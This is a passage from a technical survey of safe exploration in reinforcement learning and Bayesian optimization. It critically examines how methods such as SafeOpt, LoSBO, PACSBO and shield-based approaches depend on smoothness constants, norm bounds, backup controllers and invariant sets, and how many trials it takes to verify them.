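The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is acceptable. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It has no recovery policy, and the only safety information it needs from the environment is a signal indicating whether a failure has occurred. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning online from this signal alone must fail a few times. The signal stays at zero until the first failure, so before then it can't distinguish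 safe states from dangerous ones.

They prove that the total number of failures over $T$ transitions grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if the designer tightens the permitted failure probability at the right rate. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and does not cover the rule of acting after 100 rejected attempts. That rule can break the guarantee early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

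On five simulated tasks, the method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The agents failed quite a few times at first, even when the permitted failure probability was zero. The average failure rate generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

More recent work has produced very safe policies by the end of training. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a safety critic without a known set of safe actions. They cap the value of each action at the critic's safety estimate, so a high reward cannot make up for danger. In 1,500 test runs on each of 11 simulated tasks, the average cost per run was at most 0.03 on every task and rounded to 0.00 on seven. The method also earned more reward than a separate safety filter on ten of the tasks.

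These figures describe finished policies, so they do not show how many failures the agent needs to learn. The method also needs more than a failure signal. The designer has to supply a safety margin that varies continuously with the state, so that the agent can learn from near misses. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such a margin is often hard to specify outside the laboratory, and that their theoretical guarantee does not strictly hold when neural networks replace exact calculation.

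### Where the failures happen

Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately produced the 649 violations in the surgical robot's stored data by placing the arm at random positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. This is a sensible way to learn about collisions, since a controlled bump under supervision does less harm than an uncontrolled one. But the learning agent's initial knowledge then depends on violations that occurred before it began learning.

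On the block task, the method did much worse without the stored data, while switching off later updates to the critic and the recovery policy did far less harm. The agent still did well with 1,000 stored transitions instead of 20,000. About 18 of those 1,000 would have been violations if the proportion was the same as in the full set.

Other methods move the failures to an earlier phase of training. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe a first phase in which the agent trains its critic by exploring both safe and unsafe states. The agent then uses the critic while learning new tasks. It fails less often on those tasks partly because it has already failed during the first phase. If that phase takes place in a simulator, nothing breaks, but the designer again has to judge how closely the simulator matches the real system. A padded laboratory has real physics, but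 its floors and obstacles may differ from those the agent will meet later.

People can also supply examples without causing a failure. For *SEVI* (2026), operators remotely steered a real robot from positions close to failure back to safer ones, and the recovery policy learned from the recordings. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses experts' ordinary behaviour and assigns low values to states unlike any the experts visited. On four simulated tasks, it violated constraints less than methods that try to infer the constraint explicitly, but it gave up some reward where the agent had to interact with objects.

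Both approaches depend on someone who can already operate the system safely. Even Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who assume very little, started their four-legged robot with a controller that could keep it standing, because learning to walk without one was too hard.

### When failures cannot teach enough

If the first violation destroys the system, the agent cannot use what it has learned. The delivery robot could discover that the third corridor's floor is too weak only by falling through it. Recovery RL resets the environment after every violation, which is impossible with a lost spacecraft or an injured patient. Thananjeyan (2022) observes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* that many impressive results exist only in simulation because unsafe behaviour in the real world can cause damage.

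For cases where visiting an unsafe state would do too much harm, Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest giving the agent a few examples that people have marked as safe or unsafe. In a test with a simulated car, 1,000 such examples considerably reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them. They also concede that, without further assumptions, their approach will fail on some difficult tasks, such as those where the agent struggles to stay stable. They propose starting with tasks where safety is easier to achieve and working up to harder ones.

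Rare failures pose a different problem because they take a long time to collect. If a machine fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting 18 failures takes about 180,000 runs, or 125 days at one minute per run. Even then, 18 examples might cover only a few of the ways it can fail.

Designers can speed this up by provoking failures, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did with the obstacles. Rao and colleagues train their agent against a simulated opponent that disturbs it to cause violations, which can expose weaknesses that ordinary runs would seldom reveal. But the opponent can exploit only what the simulator includes, so if the simulated floor never gives way, the agent will not learn to avoid weak floors.

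## Can the smoothness constants be known before any data arrive?

An agent that must never fall through a weak floor has to use measurements taken elsewhere to judge whether a floor will hold. Methods that grow a safe set assume the designer knows how quickly safety can change between the measured places and the new one. Doubt that anyone knows this is one reason to accept failures instead.

The row of five cells shows the effect a wrong Lipschitz constant can have. The true margins are 2.5, 2.1, 1.6, 0.7 and −0.2, so only cell 4 is unsafe. The first measurement gives a lower bound of 2.2 on the margin in cell 0. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 per cell, the rover explored cells 0 to 3 and stopped.

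If the designer assumes 0.5 instead, the guaranteed margin in cell 4 is 2.2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so after a single measurement the rover certifies the whole row and may drive into the unsafe cell. If the designer assumes 2.5, the guarantee for cell 1 is 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, so the rover certifies nothing and never starts learning. More readings in cell 0 would not help, because the lower bound there can never exceed the true margin of 2.5.

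A wrong constant can also go unnoticed, because a run without violations doesn't prove that the constant was valid. The steepest drop in the row is 0.9, so a constant of 0.7 is too small, but a rover using 0.7 would explore the same four cells as before and never enter the fifth.

### The number SafeOpt needs

Besides a Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt needs a bound on the RKHS norm, because its lower bounds come from a Gaussian process. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write the width factor of the error band as

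$\beta_t = B + \dfrac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\dfrac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I + \dfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values for the inputs tried so far. The algorithm can compute the second term during the run, but the designer has to supply $B$ beforehand.

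Designers have generally not established the smoothness constants in advance. Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid $\beta$. Programmers set it to 2, 3 or 4, partly because older formulas gave bands too wide for the agent to explore, and partly because they had no way to find $B$, the bound on the function's norm. For a function with a norm of 10, the formula gives a $\beta$ above 10, so a band with $\beta = 2$ is less than a fifth as wide as it should be.

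Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways. For example, for a large group of kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives rapid oscillations more weight than slow ones. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these expressions and found none that gives a number from ordinary engineering knowledge.

The norm also depends on which kernel the designer picks. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, calculate it exactly for some simple functions on the interval [−1, 1], using three kernels from the widely used Matérn family. The norm of $\sin(2\pi x)$ is 4.5 with the roughest kernel, 21.2 with the next and 64.7 with the smoothest. The norm of $|x|$ is 1.5 with the roughest kernel and infinite with the other two, because the function has a kink at zero. The Lipschitz constants of these two functions are about 6.3 and 1, whatever the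 kernel.

### What happens with a guessed bound

Fiedler and colleagues tested the common choice of $\beta = 2$ on 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each and checked whether the function stayed inside the band. On average, a function left the band for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, but the standard deviation was 3,882, so some functions left it far more often than others. The measurements lay between 0 and 1 while the check ran from −2 to 2, so many of these failures may have occurred far from any data, where the safety proof still requires the band to contain the function.

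They then ran SafeOpt itself, with part of each function below the safety threshold. They calculated each Lipschitz constant from the function and added 10%, so a wrong Lipschitz constant could not explain the violations. The table shows the results of 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10. The last column compares the best setting found with the best possible one.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst function | Final performance |
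|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, the average violation rate is below the 1% the designer allowed. But an engineer usually has one machine, and the guarantee is meant to hold for that machine. If it behaves like the worst function in the test, more than one run in eight ends in a violation.

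Guessing the norm too high is safe, but it keeps more runs from starting. Even with exactly the right norm, almost a third of the runs never started, and with twice that norm, more than two thirds never did. These runs still score for their starting setting, so the last column understates the damage. Fiedler and colleagues add that a designer who wants to be cautious can't tell which values are cautious.

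A correct norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. In another test they made the kernel's length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar values, four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the average rate across functions cannot exceed the rate on the worst one, but both are far above 1%.

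### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. The name stands for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It keeps most of SafeOpt but takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. After a measurement $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies a new setting $x'$ if

$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ the Lipschitz constant, $d$ the distance between the settings and $h$ the safety threshold. The rover in the row of cells was already using this rule, with $E = 0.3$.

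The Gaussian process now only chooses which of the certified settings to try next. A bad kernel or $\beta$ can slow the search but cannot cause a violation, so engineers can tune both freely, even during a run. If $L$ and $E$ are valid and the starting setting is safe, every trial is certain to be safe, not just very likely to be.

This has a few drawbacks. The noise must be bounded, which Gaussian noise is not. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend accounting for false alarms, because an unlucky reading at a setting that is only just safe can fall below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. In their experiments, they set $E$ to twice the true noise bound for this reason. SafeOpt's proof that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely can does not carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in unusual cases, although they never saw this happen.

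LoSBO started more often than SafeOpt with the correct norm, and it found better results. But the experiments gave LoSBO a correct Lipschitz constant $L$, calculated from the functions it was meant to learn. They tested wrong norms, wrong length scales and a wrong kernel, but not a wrong $L$. They show that a known Lipschitz constant is more useful than a known norm, but not whether a designer can know that constant before any data arrive.

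In their 2025 paper on control, Fiedler and colleagues apply the argument to engineers who tune a controller on a running plant and have no safe trial period for finding out which $\beta$ works. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a norm bound. For $L$, they suggest using physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and leave the engineer to judge each case.

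### A Lipschitz constant for a real car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) put this advice into practice in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. They extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated sideways jolt of 1 metre on the straight, it also had to keep its turning rate below 0.2 radians per second, because a badly tuned controller would make it start to swerve.

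They scaled each controller parameter to run from 0 to 1. For the first test, with one parameter, they assumed that the largest distance from the path changes by at most 4 metres over the parameter's full range. Suppose a lap's largest distance is 1 metre and the measurement error is at most 0.1 metres. The remaining margin is 0.9 metres, so this constraint allows any value within 0.9 / 4, or about 0.23, of the one just tested. For the second test, with three parameters, they raised the constant from 4 to 10, which reduces how far the next setting can be from the last to 0.09.

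The car stayed within both limits in all 15 trials with one parameter and all 13 with three. The first test improved the controller's score by 70% and the second by a further 28%. A communication fault corrupted some measurements, but the method tolerated the errors.

These are good results, but 28 trials are weak evidence that the constants were valid, since a rover with a constant of 0.7 also has a clean record. In the earlier simulations, an older method with a guessed $\beta$ had no violations either. The constants came from a grid of simulated settings, experience with simulation and expert knowledge. For the turning rate, Menn and colleagues used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the road, so an expert's "known" constant can vary by a factor of two within one project. With 3 on the road, each lap would have certified settings only half as far away.

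### Estimating the norm instead of guessing it

Other researchers keep the norm and try to learn it during the run. The obvious estimate is the norm of the Gaussian process's mean, which can be computed exactly. But this estimate approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so it errs in the dangerous direction.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, get an estimate from above in two steps. First, they train a small neural network on artificial functions whose norms they know. It learns to predict a function's norm from the norm of the Gaussian process mean and from how densely the agent has sampled. Then they generate thousands of random functions that pass through the real measurements, apart from noise, and calculate their norms. The network's prediction counts as large enough if it is at least

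$\dfrac{1}{q}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{q}\|\rho_j\| + w$

where $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_q$ are the random functions and $w$ is a margin for having drawn only finitely many of them. If the norms can range over 10 units, 5,000 random functions and a failure probability of 10% give a margin of about 0.17. When the prediction is too low, PACSBO draws more functions, and in the end it multiplies the prediction by a safety factor that the user chooses.

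With few measurements, the random functions vary widely and the required value is high. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The agent therefore starts out cautious and becomes less so as it learns.

PACSBO replaces the known bound with an assumption that the real function's norm is no higher than the average norm of the random functions. The margin $w$ accounts for sampling error in the random functions, but it does not help if the real function is unlike them. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the random functions are too smooth. The theorem also covers only the norm estimate, so it does not prove that the algorithm is safe.

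### A guarantee for the whole algorithm

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give that proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). They also don't need a separate Lipschitz constant, because the norm and the kernel together limit how fast the function can change.

Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and sorts them by norm. It discards the largest norms, which may be outliers, and uses the largest that remains as its bound. A formula sets how many it may discard, nearly 80 with the paper's settings. The bound can fall as new data arrive but never rise, so if it is too low, later data cannot correct it.

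The new assumption is that the norms of the random functions and of the real one are independent draws from the same probability distribution. This is like estimating a stranger's height from measurements of 1,000 other people, which works if the stranger comes from the same population. Under this assumption, with 99% confidence, the bound is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. After allowing for a 1% chance that the error band fails even with a high enough bound, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The theorem therefore allows a violation in about one run out of nine, which is a lot for a machine that must not fail. The designer can require more certainty, but this makes the bound larger and exploration slower.

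In practice the method did better than that:

- The bound was too low for 2 of 200 test functions whose norms ranged from 1 to 10.
- On a function with a norm of 5, the agent stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt violated the threshold with an assumed norm of 1, and with 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting in the available trials.
- On six simulated control tasks, the agent started from a policy trained in a slightly different simulator. It improved the policy every time without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small norm failed often and with a large norm mostly got nowhere.
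- On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright, the agent tuned two controller settings in 30 trials, all of them safe.

The agent explored faster partly because it estimated a separate norm for small regions around the settings it had tried. A function may be smooth where the machine works well and very rough where it does not, and a single norm for the whole range has to be large enough to cover the rough part.

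The 200 test functions were built from random kernel functions in much the same way as the method's own random functions, so that test nearly ensures that the method's assumption holds. A real machine's behaviour does not come from a distribution that a programmer chose. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept that they are in effect placing a prior on the unknown function. They reply that anyone who guesses a norm does so too, and that their version can at least learn from the data. This is a fair defence of the method as an improvement on guessing, but the guarantee still depends on how many kernel functions the designer chooses to combine and how large the designer allows their coefficients to be.

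The 2026 paper by Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler brings together a critic of norm bounds and a leading author of the estimation methods. It accepts that finite data by themselves give only a lower bound on the norm, and that no reliable estimation method with a solid theoretical foundation existed before. Wenzel and colleagues measure a function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the curve through the points each time, and extrapolate to a grid with no gaps. If $h$ is the largest gap, they fit

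$\text{norm}^2 \approx c - c' h^{b}$

and take $\sqrt{c}$ as the estimate. Recent theorems show that the norm really does approach its limit at such a rate if the function is a little smoother than the kernel requires. A second version aims for an upper bound. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ with the smoothest kernel, the true norm is 64.69 and the two versions gave 64.73 and 65.03. According to the paper the second version always came out above the true value, but in one case its own table shows it 0.00007 too low.

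This accuracy took up to 513 noise-free measurements in one dimension and 6,561 in two, spread over the entire range. A rover can't use this approach because it would have to visit the unsafe cells to take the measurements. The approach does suit functions that run on a computer. In the paper's main application, the function is a slow controller for a chemical reactor, which engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. They can query the slow controller at any input without affecting the reactor.

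### Lipschitz constants have the same problem

In defense of the norm, Tokmak and colleagues point out that LoSBO needs a bound on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, that both are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

Many papers assume that the constant is available. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) calls this assumption reasonable because methods exist for estimating the constant from data. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* also mentions estimation, and adds that a Lipschitz bound is the more intuitive one to ask for. Yang and colleagues call the estimated constant critical prior knowledge and describe how to get it from stored data. Their method picks random pairs of records, calculates how much the outcomes differ per unit of difference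 between the inputs, and keeps the steepest slope. After repeating this many times, it fits a curve to the steepest slopes and takes the value at which their distribution should end as the estimate.

Estimates of smoothness constants from data become exact only with unlimited data. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that with limited data they hold only with a certain confidence. Collecting the data safely is a worse problem. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimation for their own method because every measurement used for it would already have to be safe.

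In the row of cells, for example, suppose the designer has exact stored measurements from cells 0, 1 and 2, with margins of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.6. The margin drops by 0.4 and then 0.5, so the steepest slope in the data is 0.5 per cell. The rover used this same constant to certify cell 4. The fitted curve might give a higher value, but that would be an extrapolation from gentle ground to a slope where there are no data.

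A reading in cell 3 might not reveal that 0.5 is too low. The rover would measure a drop of 0.9 from cell 2, but each reading can be off by up to 0.3, so the true drop could be as small as 0.3. Comparing all four cells shows only that the margin falls by at least 0.4 per cell somewhere. With one reading per cell, the rover would have to measure in the unsafe cell to discover the mistake.

Taking the steepest slope thus tends to give too low a value when data are scarce, which is when a shield most needs protection. The random functions of Tokmak and colleagues tend to give too high a value at first. Tokmak and colleagues suggest their approach might also be used for Lipschitz constants, which would be worth trying.

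### Limits that come from physics

Some Lipschitz constants need no estimation. If a robot moves by one metre, its distance to the nearest wall changes by at most one metre, so the constant is exactly 1 in any building. A robot with a top speed of 2 m/s that checks its surroundings ten times a second can get at most 20 cm closer to a fixed obstacle between checks. A 2-kilowatt heater supplies enough energy to warm 10 kilograms of water by at most about 3 °C in a minute. Limits on force also limit acceleration, and a sensor's specification may give a limit on noise.

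In all these examples, a fixed mechanism connects the input to the quantity that must stay safe. The rover is a harder case. Its safety depends on the slope of the ground, so it needs a limit on how fast the *slope* changes, and knowing the steepest slope that loose soil can hold would not provide that limit.

Smoothness constants are even harder to know in advance for controller settings, because the effect of a small change can build up over a whole run. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by $a$ at every step. If it starts at a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps it is at about 0.00005 with $a = 0.9999$ and about 22,000 with $a = 1.0001$. They use the example to explain why norms are large near unsafe settings, but it also shows why a Lipschitz constant is hard to choose. Any constant that covers both settings must exceed 100 million,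 and one that an engineer measured among stable settings would be far too small at the edge of stability. A good simulator can show roughly where that edge is, so the reliability of the constant for controller tuning depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

The RKHS norm depends on the kernel, so it can't be looked up like a physical quantity. On present evidence, a designer can know it in advance only for a function that a computer can already evaluate safely everywhere. The proofs for SOOPER and for several methods that grow a safe set, including SafeOpt, assume a known bound on this norm, so their guarantees depend on a number that the designer of a real machine does not have. The good safety records of these methods come from tuned values of $\beta$ or $\lambda$. The same difficulty affects shields that use a learned Gaussian process to predict whether a backup controller will rescue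 the system.

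## Where the backup controller comes from and whether it can be checked

A backup controller has to work from the first step, when the learned model is least accurate. Someone must therefore design it without that model and know from which states it works. Berkenkamp and colleagues discuss earlier methods that start with a backup policy for the whole state space, such as the one by Hans and colleagues, and say it is unclear how to find such a policy.

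In most published experiments, the researchers found it by using the equations that the agent was not allowed to see.

### What the experiments were given

Goodall calls the dynamics unknown and assumes "privileged access" to a linear backup controller and its invariant set. The appendix explains that, for the cart-pole, Goodall linearised the true equations of motion around the upright position, replacing them with a straight-line approximation that is accurate for small tilts. The standard method for the linear quadratic regulator then gave the four numbers that convert the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation, into a push. A software toolbox called AROC computed the invariant set for this controller, allowing for the known limits on disturbances. Goodall used the same procedure for the car in the valley.

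Hopper's equations are too complicated for this, so Goodall used finite differences, which involves slightly changing the simulated robot's state and motor torques, recording how the simulator's next state changes, and building a linear model from the results. This would hardly be possible on a real Hopper, because the robot would need a working controller to hold it up during the measurements.

In the obstacle and road tasks, the backup controller brakes by pushing against the current velocity. In the first obstacle task, each step of braking reduces the speed by about 15%. Goodall counts every state in the obstacle tasks as part of the invariant set, and the shield checks whether the agent can stop within 20 or 40 steps without touching anything.

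A backup controller can be wrong even when its equations are available. In the one-dimensional road task, the speed must stay below 0.01, and Goodall takes all permitted speeds as the invariant set because some action can always slow the agent down. But the safety proof requires the backup controller itself to keep the speed within the limit under any disturbance. At a speed of 0.01, the printed controller lowers the speed by only 0.00014 per step, while a disturbance can raise it by 0.001, so the agent could exceed the limit while following the backup controller. Full braking near the limit would fix this, because it would lower the speed by 0.002 per step. The trained agent had no violations in this task, but the assumption behind its guarantee is false for the printed numbers.

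Gronauer and colleagues used controllers closer to what an engineer might design without the equations. For a simulated drone and a robot arm, they used simple proportional controllers, which push back in proportion to the error. The controllers for a pendulum and a cart-pole were slightly more elaborate. Each controller supplied 8,000 recorded steps, which would take less than three minutes on a machine that makes 50 decisions a second. They estimate that designing such a controller takes a few rounds of trial and error, since it only has to hold the system near its starting point. Errors do no damage in a simulator, but they could crash a real drone.

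Gronauer and colleagues did not verify an invariant set either. Their program computes the smallest convex region containing all the states from which it has found a safe plan. This region can include states from which no safe plan exists.

The table compares six methods.

| Method | Needed at the start | Source in the experiments | Would a user have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall | Backup controller and invariant set | True equations or the simulator | With a good model, or if the machine can just brake |
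| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Policy that works near the goal; smoothness constants | Policy from a pendulum model with too low a mass and no friction | The policy, often; the constants, rarely |
| Gronauer and colleagues | Safe controller and data from it | Simple controller designed for each simulated task | If a controller already runs the machine |
| SOOPER | Policy that is safe under every model in the initial set | Mostly training on simulators with the wrong physics | With a simulator and a defensible limit on its error |
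| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Model set that contains the truth and allows at least one safe policy | For the real car, recordings of a safe policy | The recordings, if someone has driven the car; the error limit, rarely |
| SafeOpt | Safe setting; Lipschitz constant; norm bound | In tests of its safety, functions the experimenters had generated | The setting, usually; the norm bound, no |

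The norm bound is the hardest of these to justify. Controllers are easier, because engineers have long built them for machines they didn't fully understand.

### How far a rough model goes

Goodall used the true equations, but a user may not need them. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that most models are accurate near a resting point, and a backup controller has to work only there. In a pendulum, for example, the pull of gravity depends on the sine of the tilt, while a linear model uses the tilt itself. The linear model's error is 0.2% at a tilt of 6°, 4% at 29° and 19% at 57°.

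Feedback also makes up for many errors, because the controller measures the state again at every step and adjusts its action. Goodall's brake in the first obstacle task would still bring the agent to rest, apart from small disturbances, if the motor were 13 times as strong as the designer thought. An even stronger motor would make each correction overshoot by more than the last, while a motor weaker than expected would still stop the agent, but more slowly. Like the designer of the cart on a rail, the designer here needs to know which way the motor pushes and very roughly how hard.

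Experiments with inaccurate models support this. The faulty pendulum model of Berkenkamp and colleagues was good enough for small tilts. When Gronauer and colleagues added a physical model whose parameters were off by 20%, violations fell by about a factor of ten, and to zero on the pendulum.

Local knowledge is also much easier to get than global knowledge. An engineer who can keep a drone hovering in still air doesn't have to know how it behaves in a steep dive, because the agent can learn that gradually. I find this a convincing reply to the doubt that a backup controller can be found at all.

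It is less convincing about the invariant set. Suppose a controller changes the distance $e$ from the resting point according to

$e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + c\,e_t^2$

The linear model contains only the 0.8, so it predicts that the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step. The actual system is sure to move closer only if $|e_t|$ is less than $0.2/c$, which is 0.2 if $c$ is 1 and 0.02 if $c$ is 10. The invariant set is ten times smaller in the second case, even though the linear model and the controller are the same. To know how large the set is, the designer needs an upper bound on $c$, which is another smoothness constant.

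Data can take the place of the equations. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) describes how to construct invariant sets from pairs of successive states. The pairs have to cover the whole permitted region, and the designer has to supply a bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. Collecting the data may be dangerous, because it includes measuring near the edge of the region, in states from which nobody yet knows how to rescue the system.

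### Machines that can stop

Much of this difficulty disappears for a machine that can stop. A parked delivery robot stays parked on level ground, so its designer knows an invariant set without having a model. The designer does not know how far the robot travels before it stops, but the robot can measure this in an empty yard, where a failed brake test does no harm. A balancing controller cannot be tested this safely, because the machine falls if the test fails. Goodall's obstacle tasks involve machines that can stop. The brake in these tasks was calculated from the true equations, but this hardly matters because an engineer could have tuned it by hand.

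Many machines can stop safely, including wheeled robots, conveyor belts and most machine tools, but others cannot. If the cart-pole's motor stops, the pole falls, and Hopper has to balance actively even to stand still. If a quadrotor drone's rotors stop at a height of 2.8 metres, it hits the ground about three quarters of a second later. An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its backup policy has to be something like flying in a wide circle. In a chemical reactor that generates its own heat, turning off the pumps may also turn off the cooling.

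The backup policy for a system like the quadrotor has to be a controller that runs continuously. Its designer needs to know at least how much thrust the rotors produce and how quickly they respond to a command. Someone then has to check that the controller works.

### How many trials it takes

An engineer who can't prove that a controller works can test it. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and the engineer can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open is therefore the solution of

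$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

which is

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

A hundred trials without a failure thus show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To get down to 10⁻⁴, the tolerance Goodall allows at each step, takes about 30,000 trials. (The 46,000 simulated paths needed for Goodall's shield come from the same calculation with 99% confidence.)

The formula also applies to other assumptions. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (2026) uses it to bound sensor noise, taking the largest noise in any of $N$ recorded runs as the bound. After 1,000 independent runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that the noise in a new run has at most a 0.3% chance of exceeding this bound.

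On a real machine, every trial risks the failure that the engineer is trying to rule out. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would fail three times on average in 30,000 trials, and would pass by finishing them without a failure only one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller must fail no more than about once in 285,000 trials. If it fails once during the test, the engineer needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

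Goodall checked Hopper's invariant set with far fewer runs. The program tested increasingly large sets, with 256 simulated runs for each, and stopped when runs began to leave the set. By the formula, 256 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, which is more than a hundred times the shield's tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The program could test up to eight sets, which gives a bad set more chances to pass by luck, and allowing for this raises the bound to about 2%.

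Two papers deal with this kind of repeated testing. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) requires the engineer to fix the set before drawing the test samples. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) proposes using one batch of data to build the set and a separate batch to certify it.

Even a properly run test gives only an average over the starting states the engineer drew. Suppose the controller always fails in one corner that makes up 1/100,000 of the set. A test with 30,000 random starts has a 74% chance of missing that corner, but a learning agent might visit it every day because it goes wherever the reward is.

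In a simulator, 30,000 trials are easy and safe to run, but they measure the failure rate of the simulated machine. Suppose the engineer adds a margin for the simulator's error, and at each step the real machine differs from the simulated one by more than that margin with probability at most $d$. The failure probability of a 20-step rescue may then be up to $20d$ higher than in the simulator. To keep the total at or below 10⁻⁴, $d$ can be at most 5 in a million, even if the controller never fails in simulation.

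By the same formula, showing this would take 600,000 recorded steps that all stay within the margin. At 50 steps a second, a machine produces that many in less than three and a half hours. But successive steps are not independent, and recordings of ordinary driving contain very few of the emergency stops the engineer needs to know about.

Engineers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. If a car stops with 10 metres to spare in each of 50 tests, those measurements are stronger evidence of safety than a record of 50 passes alone. To estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ from them, however, the engineer must assume something about the shape of the distribution far from the data, as Goodall does by using a Gaussian.

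### Retreating when the measurements disagree with the model

A machine can also keep testing its assumptions as it runs. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) divides the dynamics into a known part and an unknown disturbance, which a Gaussian process learns. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then gives every state a safety value, which is zero at the edge of the safe set and rises towards the interior. The same computation gives a backup policy that keeps the safety value from falling, as long as the disturbance stays within its predicted range. The agent can take any action in the interior, and the backup policy takes over at the edge.

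While the system runs, it compares its measured motion with the prediction from the known part. The difference is the real disturbance at that point. A reliability margin measures how well this disturbance fits the band. The margin is 1 in the middle of the band, 0 at the edges and negative outside. If the band runs from −1 to 3, a disturbance of 2 has a margin of 0.5 and one of 2.9 has a margin of 0.05.

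When the margin falls to a threshold, such as 0.1, the system shrinks its permitted region to the contour line it is currently on, and the backup policy takes over at once. If further measurements also fit badly while the system moves inwards, the region keeps shrinking.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if two conditions hold. The margin must still be positive when the warning comes, and the band must contain the true disturbance at every point on some contour line between the current state and the original edge. The system would have to cross that line to escape, and the backup policy can stop it there even if the model is wrong everywhere else.

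Tests of the method used a real quadrotor and controlled only its height. In one experiment, the quadrotor had to follow a 60-second path designed to go too near the floor and the ceiling. On the first run, a cautious model kept it safe. The Gaussian process then learned a new model from the flight data that was too optimistic. Five seconds into the second run, the margin dropped below 0.1 and the quadrotor began to shrink its permitted region. It stayed inside the reduced region for the rest of the flight, and the data from this run produced a better model.

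Another experiment began with a limit on the disturbance that was ten times smaller than the original cautious one. The quadrotor hit the ground twice without the online check. When the check was on, the quadrotor detected the error immediately, retreated to the state it calculated to be safest, and waited there for a new model.

The theorem does not cover this second result, because the margin was negative from the start. The result is encouraging but comes from a single comparison of flights. In general, the system cannot check the contour line on which its safety depends, because it measures the disturbance only at its current state. The designer also has to supply the known part of the dynamics, which for the quadrotor included the thrust and delay of the rotors. The reachability computation is practical only for systems with few state variables.

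### Proving safety for several models

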